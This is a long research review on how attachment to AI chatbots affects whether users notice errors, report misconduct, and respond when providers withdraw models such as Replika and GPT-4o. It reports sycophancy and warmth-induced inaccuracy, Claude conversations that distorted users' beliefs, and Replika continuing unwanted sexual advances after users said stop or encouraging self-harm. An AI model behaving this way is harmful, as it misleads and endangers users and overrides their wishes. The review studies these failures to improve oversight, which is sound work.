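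A mistake can go uncorrected for several reasons. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that two medicines are safe to take together when they aren't. He may not notice the error. He may notice it but say nothing, perhaps because he doesn't want to seem rude. Or he may object, then accept the chatbot's reassurance and take both medicines. Affection could contribute to all three failures, but researchers need different methods to detect them. They can plant errors to see whether people notice, and use a private questionnaire to find objections people kept to themselves. They can tell whether people followed the advice only by recording what they did next.

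### Politeness to computers

People tend to soften their criticism when the person they are judging asks for their opinion. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) tested whether people do the same for a computer. Thirty participants did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on that computer, on an identical one or on paper. Ratings were higher and varied less when the computer asked about itself. A second study of 30 people found the same with computers that spoke. Participants had no relationship with the computer beyond one session and did not have to point out errors.

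Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text version with 132 people, most of them in their early twenties. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated it on 21 adjectives, such as "competent" and "warm". In the original experiment, the average rating was 5.6 when participants entered their ratings on the same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one. In the repeat, both averages were 5.7.

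The original gap was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is huge. Heyselaar's was −0.03, and with 74 and 58 people in the two groups, its 95% interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.31:

−0.03 ± 1.96 × √(1/74 + 1/58).

A slight politeness effect could still exist, but nothing close to the original one.

Heyselaar's main explanation is that the novelty has worn off, since people in the early 1990s were not used to computers that behaved socially. Heyselaar also suggests people may now assume all computers are connected, in which case they might have been polite to both computers. The paper questionnaire could have tested this, but Heyselaar left it out of the repeat.

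No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a current chatbot. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still apply social rules to them, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. *One size fits all?* is more sceptical because it found that people treated robots less considerately than they treat humans.

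Customer reviews offer some evidence that humanlike chatbots discourage criticism. Heimbach (2024), in *Retailers, Reviews, and… Robots?*, summarises four studies in which people reviewed products more favourably when asked by a humanlike chatbot than when asked by email. Heimbach attributes this partly to the fun of the conversation and partly to discomfort with giving bad feedback face to face. A literature review, *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, lists an experiment in which people gave more socially desirable answers to a humanised survey chatbot than to a plain one. The chatbots in the review studies asked about products, so people might be gentler still with a companion that asked about its own advice.

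Being polite may also change what users think of an answer. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* describes a chat program that offered users a ready-made thank-you message. When they sent it, they reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort. Satisfied users may have been more willing to thank it, but thanking a chatbot may also make people less inclined to look for faults.

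None of these experiments involved attached users, and attachment may not make people more polite. Many people are blunter with a brother than with a stranger. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as family might therefore miss more of its mistakes but object more readily to the ones they notice.

### Warm chatbots make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested language models rather than users. They trained five models on about 3,700 chatbot replies that they had rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. They then compared each model with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

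The warm versions made more errors in all four areas. The increase was largest for medicine (8.6 percentage points) and smallest for trivia (4.9 points). It also depended on what else the user's message contained.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| An expression of closeness to the model | Not significantly different from the question alone |
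| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

As a check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, blunt replies instead. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth itself probably caused the errors. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be. The models tested are now old, with the GPT-4o version dating from August 2024, and newer ones may handle the trade-off between warmth and accuracy better.

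The results for closeness and deference are the most relevant to attachment. Telling a warm model that the user felt close to it did not make its answers noticeably worse, and deferring to it narrowed the accuracy gap between the warm and original versions. If real relationships work the same way, a user's affection does not make a chatbot less accurate. But the researchers expressed closeness by adding a statement to a quiz question, and a companion chatbot with two years of shared conversations might respond differently.

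A warm chatbot's extra errors could still make attached users look careless when they aren't. Suppose a plain chatbot gets 12 of every 100 answers wrong and its user catches half of the errors, leaving 6 uncorrected. (Both figures are invented.) A warm version that makes 7.4 more errors gets 19.4 wrong. A user who still catches half leaves 9.7 uncorrected, about 60% more. The plain chatbot's user would leave that many uncorrected only if their catch rate fell from 50% to 19%. People who want company presumably choose warm chatbots, so a simple comparison of attached and unattached users would mix up the effect of attachment with the effect of the chatbot's extra errors.

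Users may also catch fewer than half of the errors when the model agrees with something they already believe. If the man with the two medicines already thought they were safe together, and the chatbot confirms it, he has little reason to ask a pharmacist.

AI models flatter strangers too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models still endorsed their actions too often. The paper's title also links sycophancy to greater dependence. If that is right, flattery may help create the bond between user and AI, which makes it even harder to tell whether the flattery or the bond keeps a user from objecting.

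### Users who hand over their judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which people let Claude do their thinking for them. They used AI classifiers to rate about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The classifiers judged whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and whether there were signs that it had. The data show how users behaved, but only through what they typed.

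The classifiers also rated attachment, which covered treating Claude as a romantic partner or close friend, and "authority projection", which meant placing Claude's judgement above one's own. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe authority projection in about 1 in 3,900, according to Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the paper's four authors.

Sharma and colleagues then checked what share of the conversations with at least a moderate potential for distortion showed signs of actual distortion. That share rose with the user's level of attachment. Attachment and authority projection had the strongest associations of the four risk factors they examined, ahead of dependence on Claude and personal vulnerability.

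Some of these users failed to notice Claude's errors and adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that it had confirmed. Most showed no regret. The classifiers found signs that users had adopted such beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million.

Others seem to have had doubts but followed the advice anyway. Typically they sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it (0.018% of conversations, or about 270). Their comments, which the researchers paraphrase to protect privacy, included "I should have listened to my own intuition". They objected to Claude's advice only after acting on it.

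Users asked for verdicts and scripts and mostly accepted them. They rarely disagreed openly, though they pushed back somewhat more often on what to do than on who was right. Transcripts can't show how many had reservations they didn't type.

The link with attachment may be partly an artefact of the method. The classifiers could count a bad outcome only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone who treats Claude as a partner is probably more likely to tell it what happened than someone who just wanted help with a text message. The link could also arise because lonely or distressed people are both more attached and easier to mislead. The classifiers were also fairly rough. Over 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

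Little of this evidence is about kinship. The attached users mostly treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner, and less often as substitute family. Some users who projected authority onto Claude called it "Mommy" or "Daddy", but the researchers put them in the same category as those who called it "husband", and that category was still the smallest of five. One summary lists "daddy" alongside "Master" and "owner", so some of these users were probably role-playing submission rather than trusting Claude as they might trust a parent.

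### Is it the bond or the flattery?

Anthropic argues that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient", because users often ask for a verdict and accept it without question. It also reports that each generation of its models has been less sycophantic than the last. Yet among the conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This suggests that flattery isn't the only cause, since that share should otherwise have fallen too, but the evidence is weak because the kind of people who rate conversations may have changed over that year.

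Even if flattery is only part of the explanation, attachment doesn't necessarily explain the rest. A woman who asks a chatbot to settle every argument with her husband may feel nothing for it. She may be busy or unsure of herself, and her conversations would look much like those of someone who loved the chatbot.

Users may also encourage the flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but not when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Training a model on such ratings could reward it for misleading people. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts and found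 that it did not strongly favour or discourage the problematic answers.

To separate the effect of the bond from that of flattery, researchers could keep a companion's name, memories and persona but, with the user's consent, have a less agreeable model write some of its answers. They would plant the same errors in both models' answers. If users caught more errors when the companion was less agreeable, flattery would be at least part of the cause. If attached users missed more errors than other users did with both models, the bond would be the more likely cause.

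### Attached users can still be critical

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom used the chatbot for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Participants formed deep attachments to the chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience. Attached users therefore don't necessarily hold back corrections for fear of hurting the chatbot. Users also liked the chatbots' endless tolerance, which ought to make a chatbot easier to correct than a touchy friend.

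ChatGPT users were more cautious about AI than Replika users, but this may only be because people who already like AI are more likely to sign up for a companion. The survey also relied on what volunteers said about themselves, so it cannot show whether users would catch a false answer.

A polite manner doesn't always lead people to forgive a robot's mistakes. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, people worked with robots that fetched coloured cubes or letter tiles. The researchers varied the robots' politeness without telling the participants, and concluded that it did not make up for errors. They measured enjoyment, satisfaction and trust. The participants had no long-standing bond with the robots, unlike the older Koreans who forgave their "grandchild" doll for getting the weather wrong.

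People can evidently value a chatbot and still have reservations about it. Rainie and Husser report that 35% of AI companion users in the Elon University survey find their bot too agreeable at times, while 71% agreed that AI gives them good advice. Those shares add up to 106%, so at least 6% of these users must believe both. Fewer than half (46%) had "complete" or "a lot of" trust in the information and advice they get from AI.

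These totals do not show whether the people who call AI a friend also criticize it. Some critics clearly aren't attached, such as the respondent who called AI a dangerous tool because "it validates almost every feeling or idea". But another respondent describes AI warmly, as a "friendly tool", and still corrects it.

Users can also know that a chatbot is too agreeable without noticing a particular mistake it makes. A fifth of companion users had used AI to assess whether their AI use was healthy, though an overly agreeable chatbot is a poor adviser on that question.

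### Supervising agents that act

The owner of an AI agent has to check work they didn't do, and pointing out a mistake isn't enough if they then let the agent carry on. The ALEX-3 experiment comes closest to testing this kind of supervision. Some managers in it caught fewer errors when an "AI employee" had supposedly written the documents. But the experiment tested the effect of a job title rather than attachment, and 20 minutes of checking documents is too short a time to become attached to an AI.

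Sharma and colleagues found a potential for distortion in under 1% of Claude conversations about software development, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. This does not show that people supervise technical work well, because the researchers were looking for people who handed over personal and moral decisions, and their rating scheme treated help with technical tasks as harmless. The study would not have counted a programmer who accepted a page of faulty code without reading it.

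There is even less evidence about personal agents. The high bills that some OpenClaw users faced show that their agents kept running, but not why. The owners may not have known that the agents were running, may have watched the costs rise and left them alone, or may have tried and failed to stop them. The phrase "raising a lobster" isn't clear evidence of attachment either, since some people who use it may be fond of their agent and others may just be joking.

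The reports about OpenClaw therefore don't show how often owners overrule or stop an agent when they should. The studies of chatbots don't show this either, because Sharma and colleagues screened out purely technical tool use, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without any users.

Even a count of how often owners step in would be hard to interpret. Someone who overrules an agent once a month may be neglecting it, or may have an agent that rarely goes wrong. People who "raise" an agent would probably correct it often in the first weeks and less often later. That decline is a sign of good supervision if the agent has learned from the corrections, and of inattention if it hasn't. To tell the difference, researchers would need an independent count of the agent's errors as well as a log of the owner's corrections.

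## Do people report misconduct by an AI they feel close to?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who think of an AI as family are less likely to report it. Experiments on human relationships suggest they might be, because people say they are much less willing to report a relative than a stranger. The evidence about AI users is harder to interpret. People attached to an AI companion complain a lot, but often on public forums, and often about what the company has done to the companion.

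An angry post on Reddit may reach the provider eventually, but it is weaker oversight than a direct report.

### Reporting a friend or a relative

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) asked online workers how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Each worker answered for four possible culprits, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

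| The culprit | First sample (83 people) | Second sample (142) | Third sample (151) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 5.32 | 5.42 | 5.23 |
| An acquaintance | 5.02 | 5.16 | 4.89 |
| A close friend | 4.48 | 4.31 | 4.09 |
| A close family member | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.74 |

People are much less willing to report a family member than a stranger, by roughly 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations. Only about a fifth of that gap is between close friends and family members. If people treated AIs the same way, most of their reluctance to report one would come from feeling close to it, and thinking of it as family would add a little more.

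People in the second and third samples wrote short essays before answering, arguing either that fairness matters more than loyalty or the reverse. Those who had argued for fairness were more willing to report, by 0.47 standard deviations in the second sample and 0.36 in the third. In the second sample, the essays made a big difference to willingness to report family members (4.44 after arguing for fairness, 3.56 after arguing for loyalty) and almost none for strangers (5.48 and 5.37). An app that talks about loyalty might have a similar effect on its users, but that is a guess.

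These were all predictions about imaginary crimes. In the one experiment that gave people something real to report, 157 workers saw a shoddy piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant, and could recommend blocking that person from future studies. The fairness essay again increased reporting (by 0.37 standard deviations), but the culprit was a stranger, so the experiment did not test whether closeness affects reporting.

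In ten studies with 2,847 people, Weidman, Sowden and colleagues (*Punish or Protect?*, 2020) found that participants consistently expected to protect someone close to them, especially after a severe theft or act of sexual harassment. In a typical scenario, a police officer asks whether you saw the person do it. Matthew Warren, editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, points out that participants only predicted what they would do. The researchers suspect that, if anything, people underestimate how readily they would lie for someone they love.

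*Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others* (Baldwin, Berg and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 25 such experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, and puts the largest effect, for severe offences, at 0.9 standard deviations. All of that work was American, so the researchers compared 361 Americans with 336 Japanese people, who rated how likely they were to protect the culprit on a six-point scale. Americans averaged 4.51 for someone close and 3.45 for someone distant, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The Japanese averages were 3.56 and 3.15, a gap of about 0.3. Ethnographers have described some of the strongest bonds with robots among Japanese owners, who may not cover for a robot as readily as an American might for a friend.

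In most of these studies, "close" could mean a friend, a partner or a relative. Lee and Holyoak tested kinship more directly. As McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) summarise it, adults were less willing to report a brother than a stranger, whether or not he was clearly to blame.

In five experiments with 2,170 people, reported in *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026), participants wanted the authorities to punish people close to them less, but were more likely to confront and punish them personally. This fits the earlier suggestion that people might correct an AI relative more and report it less. It is not settled, though, because Forbes and Stellar found in *When the ones we love misbehave* that people had less desire to punish or criticise those close to them.

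Even if the stricter picture is right, telling off an AI in private achieves less than telling off a brother in private, because the same model keeps talking to other people.

### What would have to be true of a machine

These results would apply to AI only if users saw a complaint as a betrayal. That is plausible if they think the company will erase or "punish" their companion, but much less plausible if they expect a bug fix. Manoli and colleagues interviewed heavy users who were deeply attached to chatbots but denied that the chatbots had real human qualities. Such users might or might not see a complaint as a betrayal.

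Berg, Kitayama and Kross (2021) found that crimes violate people's expectations more when committed by someone close to them than by someone distant, and they think this helps explain why people fail to report those close to them. For the same to happen with an AI, users would also have to expect it to behave well, and someone who has used chatbots for years may not be surprised when one lies.

Another difference is that people in the experiments mostly decided whether to report a wrong done to somebody else, while in the known complaints about companions the victim is generally the user. A case involving an AI agent could resemble the experiments more closely, for example if the agent posted fake reviews for its owner's shop. But the owner might keep quiet to stay out of trouble rather than out of loyalty to the agent.

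Loyalty can also be a reason to report misconduct. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between two loyalties, rather than between loyalty and fairness. A user might report an AI companion out of loyalty to the other people who use the app.

### Complaints about Replika

The largest collection of complaints is in *AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025). It is based on 800 reviews that complained of unwanted sexual behaviour by the companion chatbot Replika, found among 154,315 Google Play reviews of the app from 2017 to 2023. Many of these reviewers were probably not attached to the chatbot. In 79 reviews the behaviour began early on, in one case within five minutes.

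In 85 reviews, users said controls had failed. They had told the chatbot to stop, downvoted its messages or chosen a non-romantic relationship setting, but it carried on. One user had picked the "brother" option "so it wouldn't hit on me", and it still did. The researchers reworded all the reviews to protect privacy.

That review is the closest this evidence comes to a complaint about an AI relative. The family label seems to have given the user a clear standard for the chatbot's behavior, and the user complained publicly when the chatbot violated it. But this is a single case, and the user chose "brother" from a menu to avoid being flirted with, which is not the same as feeling that the chatbot was a sibling.

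The study can't show whether attached users complain less, and its method probably missed some who do. Namvarpour and colleagues excluded reviews longer than 68 tokens (about 50 words) and kept only those that software classed as negative. Either step could have excluded a long review from a user who adored her Replika but wanted it to stop sending her pictures of itself in underwear.

*Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) studied people who were more clearly attached, most of whom regarded their Replika as a friend or romantic partner. It analysed 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 that mentioned mental health. Some users shared screenshots in which Replika encouraged suicide or self-harm. Others called it "clingy" or "toxic" and compared it to an abusive partner, and some continued the relationship despite their distress. Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional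 wellness app* (2025) makes the same comparison and suggests that users may put the companion's needs above their own.

Sharing a screenshot warns other users, so these people were not simply protecting Replika. The posts don't show how many of them also contacted the company, or how many users saw something similar and told nobody. The posts are also old, and Scientific American notes that sophisticated language models were not available when Replika launched in 2017.

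### Whom users blame

The Replika reviewers blamed both the chatbot and its maker. They called the chatbot creepy, and 93 of them complained that it used romance or sex to sell subscriptions. Twenty-one criticised the company's conduct more generally, including one who wrote that it "should be embarrassed".

Users who are attached to an AI companion are more inclined to side with it. Laestadius and colleagues found that users thought the company could wrong their Replikas as well as themselves, and one accused the developers of "lobotomizing" lonely people's friends. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people with AI partners on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, using 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a survey of 43 people and interviews with 13. When an update changed how a companion behaved, these users also generally saw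 the change as something the company had done to the companion.

Users who blame the company rather than the AI may well complain more, since they can object without betraying anyone. But they may ask the company to restore harmful behaviour. If a chatbot has been encouraging a user's delusions and the company stops it, a user who thinks the company has silenced her partner will complain about the change and demand the old behaviour back, without ever reporting the original fault.

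Some users blame themselves for how their AI behaves. One person in the Laestadius study felt "extreme guilt" for "raising" a depressed Replika by being negative, but could not delete it because it was their best friend. "Raising" is a parent's word, even though this user saw the Replika as a friend. Someone who is ashamed of an AI's behaviour because they believe they brought it up badly has little reason to report that behaviour as a defect.

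Users can also excuse a companion because it is a machine. One person interviewed by Lee, Bo and colleagues was happy to overlook glitches "because he's a digital entity", which is not a reason people would have for excusing a family member.

### Shame, and fear of losing the companion

Users may stay silent about a companion's misconduct for reasons other than loyalty. To report it properly, they may have to show a stranger their most private conversations. One interviewee, P11, had told their adult children that the AI was for business. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) also found in *My Boyfriend is AI* that many users hid these relationships from family and friends. Such people may find it easier to complain on Reddit under a pseudonym than to give a regulator their name.

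Users also have reason to fear that if they complain, they will lose the companion they know. After critical press coverage and an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika's maker restricted erotic role-play. Complaints of harassment then fell sharply, so the change helped users who had never wanted the flirting, but it also altered the companions of users who had. Someone who saw that happen might reasonably decide to put up with an occasional nasty remark rather than report it.

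And some people may simply have given up, having downvoted messages again and again without effect.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing the conditions under which people report. An anonymous channel should encourage reports from users who are ashamed, and a guarantee that the companion's persona will stay the same should encourage those who fear losing it. Evidence that earlier reports led to repairs should encourage those who think reporting is pointless. If none of these changes made attached users report more, loyalty would be a more convincing explanation.

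### Attached users notice changes, but not every fault

People with AI partners can watch them very closely. In the 1,506 popular posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed, users compared model versions, reported small shifts in personality and advised each other to correct the AI at once: "When it drifts, say so." About a sixth of the posts were about model updates and loss. Such users can also complain loudly, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

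The forum's users said much less about misconduct. The study's AI classifiers found no mention of harm in 71% of posts. The most common harm was emotional dependency (9.5%), followed by confusion about what was real (4.6%). Only 2.3% raised emotional manipulation by companies, and 1.9% warned others about risks. These figures are rough because a second AI model agreed only moderately with the first, and because a forum that welcomes happy stories will attract them.

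However, these users were watching for changes in a character they loved, so they would not have noticed flattery that had been there from the first day. Sometimes the change is itself a fault, as when one user complained of a new "push for sexual interactions". Attached users can also welcome a repair. One user surveyed by Lee, Bo and colleagues was pleased that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic" after an update.

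### What complaint records leave out

Counting reports won't show whether attachment makes people less likely to report misconduct, because attached users may also see more of it. Suppose they spend five times as long with their AI as other users do, and see five times as much misconduct. If they report 10% of it and other users report 20%, each attached user will still send in two and a half times as many reports (5 × 0.10 against 1 × 0.20). A company that only counted reports would conclude that attached users were more likely to report misconduct, when they were half as likely to report what they saw.

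No public incident database or complaint channel seems to systematically record whether the person reporting was attached to the AI or thought of it as a relative. Researchers can learn this from app-store reviews only if the reviewer mentions it. Providers could add an optional question to their reporting forms about how the user sees the AI, with answers such as "tool", "friend", "partner" and "family member". But people who don't file reports would never see the question, so researchers would also have to ask ordinary users whether an AI had ever behaved badly towards them or someone else, and what they did about it.

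## What happens when a provider withdraws an AI that users are attached to?

Many users grieve in public, and some complain, organise or try to rebuild the AI somewhere else. Providers usually go ahead with the withdrawal anyway, though protests have led to at least two reversals, one of them partial. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model, and brought it back within days. Six months later it retired the model permanently. In July 2026 two Chinese companies removed the personas that users had built in their chatbots, and by mid-October there was no sign that either would bring them back.

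Nearly all the evidence comes from public posts and press interviews about AI friends and lovers. It shows how attached users put pressure on developers, but reveals little about users who see an AI as family. Such pressure is a safety problem only if the developer has good reason to withdraw the AI.

### Replika and Soulmate

When Replika's maker, Luka, restricted erotic role-play in February 2023, the Italian regulator was concerned about the risk to minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy also lost the feature, and some took this as a romantic rejection. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of the reaction by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after a major update to each.

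| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss became more common, and users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". These posts are better evidence of attachment than the overall rise in negative posts, because any unpopular update produces complaints. De Freitas points out that words such as "depressed" are not a diagnosis and that people who post on Reddit tend to be heavy users. Some upset users may also have joined the forums only to complain, which would exaggerate the change.

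Luka partly gave way. Reuters reported in March 2023 that customers who had joined before February could have the old version back, but newer customers could not. The regulator had been worried about minors, so restoring the old version for long-standing adult customers may not have weakened the protection much.

Around the time the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks questioned 58 of its users. According to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) ("When an AI companion company dies"), some of them distanced themselves from their companion in advance, and others explained to it what was about to happen. One user wrote a final scene in which they and their companion sat on a sofa holding hands until the servers went down. Most described the loss as partly emotional and partly technical, and some saw it as a metaphorical or literal death.

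How these users responded depended on what they thought the companion was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises Banks's finding that people who thought of their companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in that app grieved for something they could not get back. The same difference appears in the later cases. It probably affects how much pressure a provider faces, because users who believe they can take their companion elsewhere have less reason to fight the withdrawal.

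### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu (2026) recounts the model's history in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then rolled the update back because the answers were too flattering and agreeable. On 7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

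Users protested within hours of OpenAI withdrawing GPT-4o, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an optional "legacy" model.

However, the restored model did not always answer. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which one the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Posts under the hashtag peaked around that date, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

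The second protest therefore produced more posts but achieved less. The six months since August had given OpenAI time to improve the replacement and less committed users time to get used to it. The people still posting in February were perhaps more vocal than the August protesters but easier for the company to do without.

### What the protesters wrote

Lai collected the 1,482 English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all and found signs of a relationship with the model in about 27%, such as descriptions of it as a friend or a source of comfort. About 13% concerned dependence on it for work, and 6% contained both. Well over half the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories, so the share showing signs of a relationship was higher than 27% among the posts that fitted at least one.

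Some users saw a named persona as inseparable from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Others had more ordinary complaints. One person who ran a creative business, for example, said losing the model without notice was a huge blow to the business.

Lai also tested whether posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely to make claims about users' rights, using software that searched each post for set phrases. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9% of the others, a ratio of 1.85 (95% interval 1.28 to 2.68). Language of grief and betrayal appeared in 19.3% and 13.4% of the same two groups, a ratio of 1.44 (0.91 to 2.28), but this difference could be due to chance.

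Lai concludes that losing the choice of model turned people's grievances into claims about rights rather than just deepening their grief. The data support only part of this. The interval for grief includes 1.85, so lost choice could be as closely linked to grief as it is to rights. Judging by the percentages, only about 83 posts mentioned lost choice, and most of the effect comes from 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed". Just over half of those 31 made a rights claim. Posts that described the loss of choice more calmly made such claims no more often than the rest. Anger may explain both the strong wording and the rights claims.

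Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts that 6,270 accounts published under the same hashtag, in 38 languages, between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model sorted the posts by the reasons users gave for keeping GPT-4o, and 22,879 posts contained at least one.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
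| Its style or the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights, or the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

A post could have two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Relationships are the most common reason by a modest margin, but the category includes trust and a sense of safety as well as attachment. It covers only about 15% of the posts clear enough to analyse, since most gave no reason.

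The sorting itself is only moderately reliable so far. In a check on 200 posts, a human researcher's agreement with the majority of five AI models on the relationship category was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu has published such checks only for reasons, not for themes or demands. (The model that did the sorting was GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the one people were mourning.)

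Both studies sampled only people who chose to post under the protest hashtag #keep4o. They leave out users who preferred GPT-5, didn't notice the change or quietly cancelled their subscription. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and 6,270 accounts can't show how common attachment is among them. A few people can write many of a hashtag's posts, and the accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each. People who write for an audience may also exaggerate their grief or outrage.

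### Does attachment make people reject regulation?

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, claims that users' attachment to an AI quickly narrows the period in which companies and regulators can change its behaviour. The study covers 150 posts, mostly from X, from the first two days after GPT-4o's removal in August. Naito found attachment in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. The English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of the company.

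The gap between the languages is large, but Naito did not measure whether anyone accepted regulation. The posts were about a company's product decision, and nobody asked the users who wrote them about safety rules. To show that attachment lowers acceptance, Naito would have needed to compare how attached and unattached users reacted to the same change. The coding rules also assigned ambiguous posts to the category with the stronger emotional tone, which favoured finding attachment.

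Naito offers a rough comparison with other changes. Filters on an image generator and the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 mostly drew complaints about performance and cost, while Replika's restrictions and GPT-4o's removal drew something like grief. That fits the idea that attachment makes a withdrawal harder to carry out. But these are a handful of chosen examples, and they differ in other ways too, since the image filters didn't take away anyone's conversation partner.

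Most of what researchers know about #keep4o as a whole comes from counting posts, but the same event produced very different counts in Japanese and English. A company that watched only English-language posts could have underestimated how many of its Japanese users felt they had lost someone.

### China's removals in July 2026

On 3 July 2026, ByteDance announced that it would close the custom personas in its chatbot, Doubao, on 15 July. IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026) reports that users could still read and save their old conversations until 15 October, but could not view or recover them in Doubao after that.

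Users of Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, had less time. According to 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026), Alibaba planned to close Qwen's humanlike and user-built personas on 10 July and the rest on 15 July. Users would lose access to their conversation history with a persona once it closed. Tencent had already removed the personas from its chatbot, Yuanbao, on 30 June.

Doubao attributed the closure to a "product adjustment", but China's first national rule against AI services that induce emotional dependence took effect the same day, 15 July. ByteDance still offers personas in a separate app called Maoxiang, so the rule did not force it to give them up entirely.

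The removals affected many people, though nobody has published a current total. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Doubao already had more than 8 million personas in May 2024, when it had 26 million monthly users. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users. Many personas were work tools or toys, but others were lovers, game characters, former partners or imitations of dead relatives. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes users mourning personas they had trained for years to speak in a lost loved one's voice.

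Those last users come closest to treating an AI as family. A deadbot that imitates someone's mother is a family member to its user in a way that a game character usually isn't. Nobody seems to have studied these users separately, so it is unclear whether they protested more than the others or only grieved.

ByteDance directed users to Maoxiang but gave them no way to transfer a character with all its memories. 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"). One was a graduate student who had talked to the same character for 673 days. Because someone else had created it, she couldn't transfer any of the conversations. She rebuilt the character by hand in another app, but its answers were incoherent. Another woman, who had just lost a relative, went to her character for comfort three days after the closure and only then discovered that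 it was gone.

Three days before the deadline, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, released a free tool for exporting conversations. More than 200 people bookmarked his instructions, and dozens left comments, many reporting that their companion was back. Others refused to try, including one young man who believed that neither the memories nor the voice could be copied.

### Complaints, lawsuits and no reversal

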